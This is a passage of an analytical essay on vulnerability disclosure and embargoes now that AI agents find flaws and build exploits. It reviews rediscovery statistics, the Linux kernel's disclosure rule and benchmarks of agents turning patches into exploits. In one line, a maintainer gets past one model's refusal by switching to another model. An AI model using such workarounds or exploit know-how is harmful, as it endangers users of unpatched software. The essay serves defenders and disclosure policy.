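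Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute also tested whether publishing early helped defenders enough to make up for this. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix a flaw when the exploit code came first, compared with 53 when the patch came first. Security companies were also slower to release detection signatures, the patterns their products use to recognise an attack. Kenna and Cyentia concluded that early release harms defenders and that they had ruled out every other explanation for the 98 days.

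That conclusion is too strong, because the two organisations measured the 98 days from the release of the patch. Suppose attacks always begin ten days after a flaw becomes public. If the patch comes out on the day of disclosure, the attacks start ten days after the patch. If it comes out 60 days after disclosure, they start 50 days before the patch. The attacks now start 60 days earlier relative to the patch, although the attackers are no faster. Some of the 98 days may therefore reflect late patches. The two organisations also point out that the shift grows with the length of the observation period, so early release does not produce a fixed shift of 98 days.

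The finding that repairs were slower has a similar problem. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute measured repair time from the flaw's entry in the CVE list, when users may not yet have had a patch to install. If the patch came out several weeks late and users finished installing it only ten days late, they may even have installed it faster than usual. The measure also tracks how quickly customers install patches, while supporters of early release mostly claim that it makes vendors write them faster.

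The amount of attack activity is better evidence that public code matters. Among the flaws that attackers used, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much activity, at six times as many organisations. This is what one would expect if published code passes from a few skilled attackers to many unskilled ones, although the popularity of the affected software probably explains part of the difference too. A few flaws account for most of the spread. In the 2019 sample, only 6 per cent of the exploits were detected by more than one organisation in a hundred.

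A better test would use publication dates that don't depend on the flaw or on how attackers are behaving. Project Zero's deadlines come close, because the team sets the publication date when it reports a flaw to the vendor, and it normally publishes proof-of-concept code with the details. But the date still changes if the vendor fixes the flaw early.

### What defenders gain from public code

Supporters of publishing exploits still make Schneier's argument about pressure on vendors, and opponents still worry about unskilled attackers. When the Kenna results came out, SC Magazine reported that supporters also say published exploits help with penetration testing, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find weaknesses. In *Lessons Learned*, Stewart and Cross (2013) add the full-disclosure camp's argument that administrators who understand exactly what is wrong can protect themselves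 immediately.

The clearest benefit of published exploit code is probably that defenders can test their protections. A gallery owner who has told Snapbarn to refuse oversized pictures could upload the malicious file to a spare copy of the site and see whether the filter stops it. Without the file, the owner has to trust that the filter works. The Kenna figures would not show this benefit, because a flaw counts as open in them until somebody fixes it, even if a filter already blocks the attack. Such measures may partly explain why attacks ended earlier in Mitra and Ransbotham's data.

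Exploit code also shows the people who write detection rules what an attack looks like, but it doesn't have to be public to do so. Bilge and Dumitras describe proof-of-concept exploits as a way to help vendors understand a flaw and antivirus companies update their signatures, and a finder can share an exploit with both privately. Signatures came later when exploit code was released early, and Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute suspect this was because the release disrupted that kind of coordination. Faster signatures would have limited value, though. For 17 per cent of flaws, somebody detected an attack on the first day that a signature was in use, which suggests that attacks had already been going on unnoticed, but less than 0.2 per cent of all recorded attack activity fell on that first day.

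The evidence on pressuring vendors to patch is more favourable to publication, although it concerns disclosing the flaw, not the exploit code. Arora and colleagues cite their own earlier analysis of CERT/CC and SecurityFocus records, which found that early disclosure led vendors to release patches sooner. A finder could get much of that effect by announcing a deadline and describing the flaw without including a working exploit.

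The data in all these studies end in 2020 at the latest, when writing an exploit still took scarce skill. In 2012, Bilge and Dumitras put the market price of a new vulnerability at between $5,000 and $250,000, and published code gave attackers some of the work behind such prices for free. If an agent can do that work from a patch or a short description, publishing the exploit should increase attacks by less than it did in these studies. The announcement may still make a large difference, because attackers can learn from it which of many thousands of flaws is worth targeting with an agent.

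### Attacks in 2026

If agents had made it much easier for attackers to find flaws privately, a growing share of attacks should begin before publication. The available figures do not show this yet. In *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), VulnCheck, a company that sells information about exploits, examined 495 flaws for which the first evidence of attacks appeared between January and June. It found that 23.4 per cent of them were attacked on or before the day they were published in the CVE list. The share was about 29 per cent in 2025 and, according to Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026*, 23.6 per cent in 2024. Such flaws also became slightly less frequent, with 116 in the first half of 2026 compared with 256 in all of 2025.

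| First evidence of attacks | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| More than a year after | 36.2% | 29.9% |

The larger change came in the month after publication, when the share rose from 9 to 15 per cent. This fits the idea that attackers now use public information faster, but the fall in attacks before publication almost cancelled out the rise. By the 31st day, attackers had begun exploiting 38 per cent of the flaws in the 2025 group and 39 per cent in the 2026 group. The median time from publication to the first evidence of attacks fell from 120 days to 80. In the VulnCheck report, Garrity takes this as a sign that exploitation is getting faster, but part of the fall came from having fewer flaws that had already been public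 for over a year.

However, Rapid7 (2026), another security company, reports that the number of newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed attacks rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. Garrity's counts of flaws that attackers used within 31 days of publication barely changed, at 196 for 2024, 194 for 2025 and about 200 for the first half of 2026. The two companies count different sets of flaws. Rapid7 includes only those scoring at least 7 out of 10 for severity, while a third of VulnCheck's entries for 2026 concern content management systems, many of them in plugins for the website software WordPress.

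Attacks have also grown more slowly than the supply of known flaws and public code. New CVE entries rose by 45 per cent from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, but newly exploited flaws rose by only 10 per cent. VulnCheck (2026) also reports that public proof-of-concept code increased significantly during 2025, when attackers used about 1 per cent of vulnerabilities. At least in the short run, something other than a shortage of flaws or code seems to limit how many flaws attackers use.

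Garrity also found confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had discovered with the help of AI. That is 1.3 per cent, close to the rate for all flaws. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings by its Claude models in Project Glasswing, but only 126 had become CVE entries, and attackers had used one of those. Garrity concludes that the danger has been real but modest, and overhyped.

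As evidence about rediscovery, this is weaker than it looks, because it covers flaws that researchers found and reported and includes little about those that attackers' agents may have found. Most of the Glasswing findings have no CVE entry, so an attack on one of them would be hard to recognise. Attacks can also take a long time to confirm. One that began in April 2026 and stayed hidden for 312 days, the average in Bilge and Dumitras's data, would come to light in February 2027.

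## How often separate searchers find the same flaw

Nobody can directly observe how long attackers take to rediscover a flaw, because criminals have good reason to keep quiet and researchers who find it second often have no reason to mention it. Estimates of $M$, the average time to rediscovery, therefore come from indirect counts.

Duplicate reports are the easiest thing to count. Suppose someone reports the Snapbarn flaw on 1 March and the vendor releases a fix in version 4.2 on 1 May. A second researcher who finds the flaw in April sends a duplicate, but one who finds it in June sees that it is already fixed and sends nothing. Because the count stops when the fix appears, a vendor that repairs quickly will receive few duplicates, however easy its flaws are to find.

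The other method starts from a private stockpile of flaws and checks how many of them outsiders have disclosed after a set period, such as a year. Fixes don't end this count early. But stockpile owners choose flaws they expect to last, and the count misses anyone else who found one and kept it secret.

Both counts also rise with the number of people searching. Suppose a program has 1,000 equally findable flaws and each searcher finds ten at random. With two searchers, each finds on average 1 per cent of the flaws the other finds. With fifty, on average 39 per cent of the flaws one person finds are also found by at least one other, although no flaw has become easier to find. If all fifty use the same tool, which can detect only 200 of the flaws, the figure is 92 per cent.

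### Estimates from before agents

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, responded to Rescorla by counting rediscovered flaws in Microsoft's security bulletins, which credit the people who reported each flaw. Just under 8 per cent of the flaws in the bulletins from 2002 to 2004 had more than one independent finder. The true share was probably higher, since the bulletins leave out anyone who found a flaw and didn't report it.

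In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017), of the RAND Corporation, studied a real stockpile of 207 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. Outsiders disclosed 5.7 per cent of the flaws in the stockpile in a typical year, and less than 1 per cent in a typical 90-day period. The average flaw stayed out of public view for almost seven years.

In the same year, Herr, Schneier and Morris published *Taking Stock*, which counted duplicates among more than 4,300 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, OpenSSL and Android from 2009 to 2016. They estimated that 15 to 20 per cent of flaws had a second finder within a year. For Android alone, the share was 13.9 per cent after 60 days, 20 per cent after 90 and just over 21 per cent after 120. It may have levelled off because fixes had come out by then and people had stopped reporting duplicates.

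If rediscovery is equally likely every day, as in the earlier model, each of these figures implies a value of $M$:

| Estimate | Rediscovered | Implied $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment, Microsoft | just under 8%, no fixed period | none |
| Ablon and Bogart, private stockpile | 5.7% in a year, or an average life of 6.9 years | 7 to 17 years |
| Herr and colleagues, four products | 15 to 20% in a year | 4.5 to 6 years |
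| Herr and colleagues, Android only | 20% in 90 days | 1.1 years |

The disagreement mattered much more for governments deciding whether to hoard flaws for years than for a 90-day embargo. If attackers rediscovered flaws as fast as Android's reporters did, withholding them for 90 days would still prevent about 81 of the 90 days' worth of harm. At the RAND rates, it would prevent more than 88 days' worth.

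### Duplicate reports in 2026

Linux kernel developers now assume that rediscovery is much faster. According to *Security bugs* in the kernel's documentation, flaws found with AI "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day".

In *Documentation*, a discussion of the Linux kernel's security guide, the maintainer Willy Tarreau (2026) wrote that the number of duplicate reports had "exploded", with up to three reports of one flaw within two days. The kernel's private security list used to receive two or three reports a week. By March 2026 it was getting five to ten a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*.

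Other projects also receive reports of the same flaw from separate searchers. On oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software, Jeremy Stanley (2026) started a thread in April called *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. Clemens Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, replied that independent groups were reporting the same flaws while they were still under embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer who posts as Greg KH (2026), said that duplicate reports of kernel flaws arrived within the few days it took to merge a fix.

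Douglas Bagnall (2026) estimated in the same thread that "maybe a third" of the valid security flaws in Samba, a file-sharing program, had more than one report. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation put duplicates at roughly 30 per cent of reported Linux security bugs, according to The Register's *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*. The overlap was smaller for OpenAI's bug-finding agent. It had led to 14 CVE entries, and other people had also reported two of those flaws, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI says Codex Security scanned 1.2 million commits*.

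These numbers are hard to compare with the older ones because the share of reports that are duplicates doesn't determine the share of flaws found more than once. If 30 of 100 reports are duplicates, there are 70 distinct flaws. If each duplicate concerns a different flaw, 43 per cent of the flaws have a second finder, but if ten flaws account for all 30 duplicates, only 14 per cent do. Some reports also concern flaws that developers fixed weeks earlier, and a reporter's agent may have learned of such a flaw from the fix.

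The missing time period matters more. If others rediscover a third of flaws within five days, $M$ is about 12 days. If that takes 90 days, $M$ is about 222 days. When the attack does ten times as much harm per day as keeping users uninformed, the best embargo is four weeks in the first case, while in the second even 90 days is not too long. Ablon and Bogart, and later Herr and colleagues, measured the share of flaws that others rediscover within a fixed time, but no study from 2026 appears to have done so.

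The growth in reports could also explain many of the duplicates. The kernel list gets about twenty times as much mail as it did two years earlier, and in the example with 1,000 flaws, increasing only the number of searchers raised the overlap from 1 to 39 per cent. Growth explains the timing less well. If ten people found an old flaw independently over a year, the chance that any three of them would find it within two days of each other is about 1 per cent. A more likely cause is something that affects all the searchers at once, such as the release of a better model.

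If so, the chance of rediscovery changes over time. A flaw can go unnoticed for ten years, and then several searchers can find it in the same week. Someone who finds a flaw with a newly released model has some evidence that others will soon find it too, even if it had gone unnoticed for years.

### Anthropic's backlog and OpenAI's kernel search

Anthropic has unintentionally built something like a stockpile of flaws. In Project Glasswing, its models find them much faster than people can check and report them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings after almost five months. Of these, 2,736 were in Anthropic's public ledger and fewer than a tenth had reached a maintainer. Somebody had patched 18 of the flaws revealed in the ledger before Anthropic reported them.

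The 18 overlapping findings amount to 9 per cent of the 202 findings that the ledger lists as fixed, but 0.7 per cent of all its entries. The 9 per cent figure is probably too high, because flaws that already have a patch reach the "fixed" group sooner than the rest. The 0.7 per cent figure is probably too low, because most entries don't yet include enough detail for an outsider to check. The ledger marks only two findings as duplicates.

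An early patch also doesn't prove that somebody else had noticed the danger, because a maintainer can remove a flaw by accident while rewriting the code. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* describes one clear case of overlap, an OpenSSL flaw that the security company AISLE found, and supplied a fix for, well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity calculated in June that Anthropic's backlog would take about 2.4 years to clear at the pace up to then, and expected others to find many of the same flaws in the meantime. Anthropic could use this backlog to provide the missing measurement of how often that happens, by publishing the date it found each flaw and the date anyone else disclosed it.

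In one run costing $1.2 million, OpenAI's system found and validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that let a user with limited access take over the machine, according to the company's *A thousand fewer paths to root*. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that a third of them were being publicly discussed.

Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many fish are in a pond. They tag one catch and release it, and if a third of a second catch have tags, the first catch was about a third of the fish in the pond. By the same reasoning, everyone else had publicly found about a third of the kernel flaws that OpenAI's system could find. The true share is probably smaller, because people with similar tools tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones. This overlap is high by older standards, but it also suggests that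 most of the flaws an expensive search could find were not yet public.

At the Pwn2Own hacking contest, researchers win prizes by demonstrating exploits they have kept secret until then. Two days before the 2026 contest in Berlin, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw found with GPT-5.5, and five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). If the patch was the reason, several teams had been relying on the same flaw. That would be far more overlap than in the RAND stockpile, although contestants all target the same few programs on the same date.

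### The same model on the same code

People who expect fast rediscovery often assume that agents behave alike. In the oss-security thread, Jacob Bachmeyer advised maintainers to assume that any model will give "a similar result to another person who asks a similar question". Laboratory tests support this assumption for some flaws but not others.

In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave ten cheap models the source files containing 95 flaws that AISLE's AI system had already found, but not the flaws' descriptions or fixes. A rediscovery counted only if the model identified the same code, cause, conditions for attack and effect. With four attempts at each flaw, the best model found 65 of the 95. Three inexpensive models together made twelve passes over the whole set, found 70 of the flaws and cost $66 to run.

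A single attempt was much less reliable, finding on average 68 per cent of what the same model found in four. Most of the flaws a model found were missing from at least one of its four lists. Some flaws were also much harder to find than others. When the models first prepared a short briefing on the code, all ten found 21 of the flaws, and all ten missed another 11. Eighteen of the 21 easy ones were in JavaScript or PHP, languages used mostly for websites, and nine of the 11 hard ones were in C, the main language of the Linux kernel.

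David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, tested three models on six harder flaws in operating systems and video software, all linked to Claude Mythos Preview. Each model was again given the right files and had three attempts at each flaw. Six of the 54 attempts succeeded. Five of the successes came from GPT-5.5, which found one FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts. The models usually settled on another plausible flaw in the same file and stopped looking. The test understates what attackers could do in late 2026, because each stage was limited to 15 minutes and two of the models dated from mid-2025. The results list one of those two as Claude Opus 4.7, but its identifier belongs to the older Opus 4.

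Both tests leave out the search for the right file, which is a large part of the work in a program the size of the kernel. AISLE also sells vulnerability scanning, and its models may have seen some of the published fixes during training. The results are therefore poor estimates of how quickly people rediscover flaws in practice, but better evidence that rediscovery is very uneven. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, which reports 300 repeated scans of JavaScript code. Findings that matched a reference list were stable, while the models' extra findings varied heavily from run to run.

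An average $M$ for AI-found flaws therefore obscures the differences between at least two groups. Some flaws turn up whenever anyone runs a model over the file, so keeping them secret helps for days at most. Others take luck, many attempts or an unusual approach to find, so even after a model finds one, it may be a long time before anyone else does.

### Whether criminals have the same flaws

Duplicate reports come from people who choose to report flaws, so they show that anyone with similar tools and the same target could find a flaw, but not that a criminal has looked for it. Bachmeyer (2026) pointed out later in the oss-security thread that the other finder may be friendly, in which case the maintainer gets a duplicate report, or hostile, in which case attacks begin during the embargo.

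We can use the duplicate rate among honest searchers to estimate how often criminals find the same flaws only if we know the ratio of criminals to honest searchers, and nobody has a good estimate of that ratio. Suppose a third of flaws are found by at least one more honest searcher before they are fixed. If searchers find flaws independently, that is an average of 0.41 extra honest finders per flaw. Criminals would then find about 4 per cent of the flaws in the same time if there were one equally capable criminal for every ten honest searchers, and a third if there were as many criminals as honest searchers.

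Ten years of public records, like VulnCheck's figures for 2026, show little sign that criminals are finding these flaws in bulk. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) reviewed those records in *SoK* and found that the time from disclosure to attack "has not shifted noticeably so far", though some private attacks may not have come to light yet.

The embargo on the Dirty Frag flaws in the Linux kernel failed in May 2026. A researcher named Kim had reported the flaws privately on 30 April. On 7 May an unrelated and still unidentified third party published an exploit, The Record reports, and Kim released a full account and a working exploit the same day, before any patch existed. The third party may have found the flaws independently within a week of Kim's report, or may have worked from a public clue. Techzine writes that the third party had "already deciphered" the problem, which fits either explanation.

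### The kernel's rule

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued on 6 May 2026 that a flaw found with ordinary AI tools is by definition not secret, and that developers should handle all such flaws in public. He thought secrecy was the only reason to have a private security list, and that secrecy made flaws harder to fix. It also made the problem of duplicate reports worse, because people who write to a private list can't see what others have already sent.

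Tarreau called this "only 99.9% true". Sometimes the person contributes more than the model does, through skill or luck, and nobody else is likely to repeat the discovery. Tarreau wanted an exception for such cases but could not word it, since most reporters wrongly believed they had done something exceptional. Peter Zijlstra (2026) suggested using effort as the test, so that anyone who had built a full exploit would report privately and everyone else would report publicly.

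Under the rule that the developers adopted in May, anyone who used AI to find a flaw must always treat it as public, even with good reasons to think it is not. Only the reproducer, the code or steps that trigger the flaw, stays private, and reporters may send it only to maintainers who ask for it. This is stricter than Zijlstra's proposal, which would have allowed people to post code that merely causes a crash.

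In November the developers spelled out the procedure. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the fix and a description now go to the public lists, while the report and reproducer go privately to the maintainers. The message that accompanies the fix must not explain how to exploit the flaw. According to the new text, keeping such a flaw private "would protect nobody". There is also a practical reason, described in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026), which is that fixes on the public lists go through automated tests and review that a privately handled fix would miss.

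Joshua Peisach (2026) argued in May that even a flaw anyone could find is still a needle in a haystack, and that announcing it draws the attention of people who would never have looked. The objection is right about slower attackers, who could account for half the potential harm in the earlier model. Peisach's example was Dirty Frag, which became public with its own website and no patch. The November procedure addresses the missing patch, because publication starts with a fix.

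Peisach also asked whether the rule could be temporary, since a program has a limited number of flaws. The 948 flaws OpenAI found suggest that the kernel won't run out soon, and developers keep adding code that may contain more. Greg Dahlman (2026) warned on oss-security that models had become much better at writing code that works than at writing secure code.

### The argument over embargoes on oss-security

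Stanley started the oss-security thread partly out of concern about leaks. Companies that run AI services use some prompts and answers for training, so a maintainer who asks a model to help fix a secret flaw might reveal it to later users. Stanley asked whether shorter embargoes would help, and thought people should not use models to write patches or advisories for embargoed flaws. Kroah-Hartman went further in the kernel discussion and said that this use in training made the data "totally public".

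Dahlman doubted that AI services could pass a flaw from one user to another so quickly. Embargoes on the lists concerned last at most 14 days, far less than it takes to train a large model, and Dahlman did not believe that services shared stored answers between customers. The timing of the duplicate kernel reports supports this view. Reports that arrive within two days of each other are too close together for training to have carried the flaw between users, and similar models reading the same code are enough to explain the duplicates. Dahlman was more worried about coding agents that read files on a developer's computer without asking.

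Stanley was also tempted to treat every flaw found with AI as trivial to find and to stop embargoing them. Dahlman answered that a flaw a small model finds on a desktop computer is different from one that Anthropic finds by spending tens of thousands of dollars. The laboratory results support that distinction, though someone who finds a flaw on the first attempt can't easily tell which kind it is. Dahlman added that abandoning embargoes would not reduce the work, and that every urgent public report interrupts other repairs.

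A vendor of AI security tools said that public reports pressure maintainers and help attackers. It added that it had sent about a dozen flaws to one large project and none had come back as a duplicate. Bachmeyer replied that many projects no longer answer such reports at all, so the lack of duplicates meant little. Secrecy also takes work, which can delay the patch. Bachmeyer suggested dropping the embargo and hurrying the fix when a duplicate report arrives. This approach uses evidence about the particular flaw, while the kernel's rule relies on how people found it. However, Bachmeyer's approach gives no warning if the second finder is a criminal.

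Bagnall's own project saw many duplicates, but Bagnall still thought there was a case for coordinating fixes. Models also make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement, so it matters more that everyone can patch at the same time. A project whose users update automatically can reasonably publish a fix at once, but Bagnall knew engineers whose full-time job seemed to be planning upgrades of a single system.

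## From a patch or a hint to a working exploit

A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. Suppose version 4.2 of Snapbarn rejects any picture whose width times height is too large for a 32-bit number. Anyone who compares it with version 4.1 will see the new check in the upload code, which shows where the error was and which pictures could trigger it. An attacker can then test pictures on private copies of both versions until they find one that 4.2 rejects and 4.1 mishandles.

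Real comparisons are messier because a new version usually contains many changes unrelated to security. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 flaws, and the source code of the fixed version typically differs from the vulnerable one by about 1,000 lines in 30 files. Many vendors also release only compiled programs, which lack the variable names and comments that explain source code.

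Even after triggering the flaw, an attacker may have much more work to do. Almost any oversized picture will crash Snapbarn, but to take over the server, the attacker has to choose pixels that get past the protections built into compilers and operating systems. Other flaws can be exploited just by triggering them. If a web server hands out private files in response to a certain kind of address, the attacker only has to request such an address.

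### Automatic exploits before 2026

David Brumley and colleagues automated the comparison in 2008. Their system located the checks that a patch had added and used a mathematical solver to calculate an input that would fail them. It produced attack inputs for five Microsoft programs. They warned that releasing a patch gradually gives its first recipients time to attack everyone else.

In 2016 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a contest in which seven computer systems attacked each other's software and repaired their own without human help. The winner, Mayhem, came from a company Brumley had co-founded. But the organisers had written the programs for the contest, and real software remained much harder. SyzDirect, a later tool that aims many generated inputs at the code a patch changed, triggered 42 of 100 Linux kernel flaws, taking nearly 12 hours on average when it succeeded. In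 *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 85 of the same flaws, and it triggered 57 of them in 17 minutes on average.

Agents can also start from a written description. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, gave agents the public descriptions of 15 known flaws, mostly in websites and web software. With five attempts at each, an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 13 of them. Nine other models and two ordinary vulnerability scanners exploited none. GPT-4's attempts cost $3.52 each and succeeded 40 per cent of the time, so each successful exploit cost $8.80 on average, compared with an estimated $25 for half an hour of an expert's time. Without the descriptions, the GPT-4 agent exploited one of the 15 flaws.

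On these figures, the description gave the agent nearly everything it lacked. It seems to have done more than help the agent find the flaw, because without it the agent still identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one.

Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, gave a simpler explanation, that the agent may have used the descriptions mainly to search for somebody else's exploits. The agent could search the web, and Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, all linked from their official database entries. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, it failed because it lacked a detail that the public exploits contained. Shanchieh Yang, a cybersecurity researcher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, told Gregory (2024) that the 87 per cent might be an overstatement. Fang and colleagues left their prompt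 out of the paper on ethical grounds but offered it on request, and Rohlf complained that nobody could verify the result from what they had published.

The gap between 87 and 7 per cent is therefore best treated as an upper limit on how much a description helped in 2024. The lower figure was also partly due to a simple agent that tended to stick to one type of attack. Schneier notes in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* that a follow-up paper found teams of agents could exploit real flaws without a description.

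### What agents can do with the code, a hint or a patch

*MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had no hint. It gave five agents 13 Android apps in the compiled and deliberately obscured form that users download, with two attempts of two hours each. The best agent broke into seven of the apps through a malicious app on the same phone. It broke into two of 12 when working remotely from an ordinary account on the app's server. Access to the source code raised the success rate across all agents only from 29 to 33 per cent. Any flaw counted, including previously unknown ones, so an attacker who doesn't mind which app to break into may not need a hint. Hints matter more to an attacker targeting one particular program.

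*CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws, gives agents very generous hints, normally the source code and a description that may include the flaw's type, cause and approximate location. The best agents in its early tests triggered about a fifth of the flaws. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) reports that by November 2026 GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, was passing 85 per cent of the tasks. Some of its inputs had triggered a different flaw from the one described, and the figure falls to 79 per cent if only inputs that triggered the described flaw are counted. Ding and Wu also found inconsistent materials in 22 per cent of the tasks, so neither figure is exact.

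Agents often fail to produce a working exploit even when they have a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents both for 898 flaws but withheld the fix. With two hours per flaw and standard protections switched off, Claude Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits and GPT-5.5 produced 120. GPT-5.5's attempts cost about $35 each, or roughly $260 per working exploit when failures are included. Success rates fell substantially with the protections on, though not to zero.

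Pu and colleagues gave their agent, which used GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the full patches for 100 exploitable kernel flaws, and it triggered 56 of the flaws in one run. Each attempt took 19 minutes and cost $4 on average. The agent succeeded less often on flaws that depend on two operations happening at almost exactly the same moment (29 per cent) than on the rest (64 per cent). A crash counted as success, so these were not full exploits.

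Wijayadi and colleagues gave their agents compiled programs from before and after the fix, with no source code or description. GPT-5.6 triggered the flaw in 88 of 100 cases and produced a working exploit in 20. Claude Opus 5 triggered it in 85 and produced an exploit in six, while Kimi K3 triggered it in 64 and produced none. When the researchers switched on standard protections, GPT-5.6 could still exploit the flaw in two of its 20 successful cases.

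The table gives the best agent's result in each test.

| What the agent received | Test | Triggered the flaw | Produced a working attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled app only | Zhang and colleagues, up to 13 apps | not counted separately | 54% from the same phone, 17% remotely |
| Source code and description | Ding and Wu, 1,507 flaws | 79% | not tested |
| Source code, description and triggering input | Wang and colleagues, 898 flaws | already supplied | 17% |
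| Source code and fix | Pu and colleagues, 100 flaws | 56% | not tested |
| Compiled program before and after the fix | Wijayadi and colleagues, 100 flaws | 88% | 20% |

The rows differ in their targets and models, so comparing them doesn't show how much a hint or a patch helps. Measuring that requires the same agent to attempt the same flaws with and without the information. Wijayadi and colleagues did this for 20 flaws. GPT-5.6 exploited five when it could compare the old version with the fixed one, and two when it couldn't. It's plausible that the fixed version helps, but a difference of three could easily be chance. Unexpectedly, the fixed version also helped agents find other flaws in the old version when the first one they found proved useless.

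When Pu and colleagues removed the messages in which developers explain their changes, the agent's success rate fell from 56 to 39 per cent. The agent triggered 23 flaws only with the message and six only without it. This is more than the usual variation between runs, since an exact repeat of the experiment lost 11 flaws and gained seven. In Wijayadi and colleagues' test, by contrast, adding a description to the patch brought no clear gain, most likely because the newer models already recovered almost every flaw from the patch alone.

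Outside the benchmarks, a patch and a short official note can be enough for an agent to produce a working exploit. In April 2026, Maine and Dang, in *An Apple Kernel Bug, Brought to You by Microsoft*, gave Claude a link to Apple's latest security notes and access to macOS before and after the update. In the note for one flaw, Apple wrote little more than that it had improved a bounds check. Within a few hours and without help, the agent picked this flaw from a list of several dozen, found the change and wrote code that crashed the older system. It then wrongly concluded that the attack worked only on computers with an unusual setting, a mistake that would have led an attacker who trusted it to discard a valuable exploit. Maine and Dang tried the attack on a computer without the setting, and it worked every time.

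Reports of even faster work are harder to assess because one success doesn't show how often such attempts fail. The security researcher Himanshu Anand used AI tools to build an exploit in 30 minutes for a patched flaw in React, a popular toolkit for web pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI*.

### Ten minutes after the cohttp fix

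On 11 August 2026, Sapphire Livingstone reported a flaw in cohttp, a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml. A specially written web address could make a server send files from outside the folder it was supposed to share. The OCaml security team usually allows a 90-day embargo. This time the maintainers posted a fix on GitHub for public review on 14 August and released it in a new version on 20 August, according to the timeline in CIRCL's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026).

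One of those maintainers was Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge. Willison (2026) recounts in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that about ten minutes after the fix appeared on GitHub, Madhavapeddy's website began receiving requests that tried this kind of attack. Madhavapeddy would normally consider a release within a week or two reasonable, but he concluded that automated systems were monitoring public code.

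Madhavapeddy also tested how useful a rumour would have been before the fix was public, and reports finding the exploit with agents "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). Claude Fable refused the task, so Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The ten minutes don't prove that anyone had read the fix, because automated scanners routinely try requests of this type on websites, whatever software the sites run. A count of similar requests from the weeks before 14 August would show whether the timing was a coincidence. In the experiment with the rumour, Madhavapeddy doesn't appear to have run the same agents without the hint. The agents might have found the flaw anyway, since it was of a familiar type and in a fairly small library. In that case, the rumour would mainly help an attacker by giving them a reason to look at cohttp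 at all.

The order of events is a more certain problem, because for six days anyone could read the fix but users had no new version to install. OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026) dates the flaw's entry in the CVE list, which many organisations rely on for warnings, to 29 August, 15 days after the fix became public. Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* page still listed the cohttp packages in all current Debian releases as vulnerable after the new version was out.

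According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, Madhavapeddy considered three remedies and found a weakness in each. Maintainers can prepare a fix in a private copy on GitHub, but then they lose the project's automated tests. They can release every fix immediately, as Chrome does, but Chrome is one program, whereas a library may be built into a hundred products that its maintainers don't control. Large cloud companies can block an attack in their networks before customers update, but open-source projects have no network of their own.

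### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

Copy Fail was a Linux kernel flaw that let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. The flaw had existed for nine years when Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found it with an AI-assisted code scanner. Lee's team reported it on 23 March 2026 and announced it on 29 April, according to TryHackMe. The kernel's developers had publicly merged the fix on 1 April, according to Splunk's *Detecting Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*, so attackers could have read the fix four weeks before the announcement.

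Copy Fail inspired Hyunwoo Kim to look for similar flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*. Kim found the two known as Dirty Frag. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) reports that Kim told the kernel's maintainers privately and also sent patches to its networking developers' mailing list, which is public. One of the two fixes entered the developers' public code on 5 May.

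On 7 May, Kim sent the details and an exploit to the private list that Linux distributions use to prepare their updates. The embargo was to last five days, or less if anyone else published an exploit, according to the timeline quoted in *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early*. Someone else published an exploit the same day.

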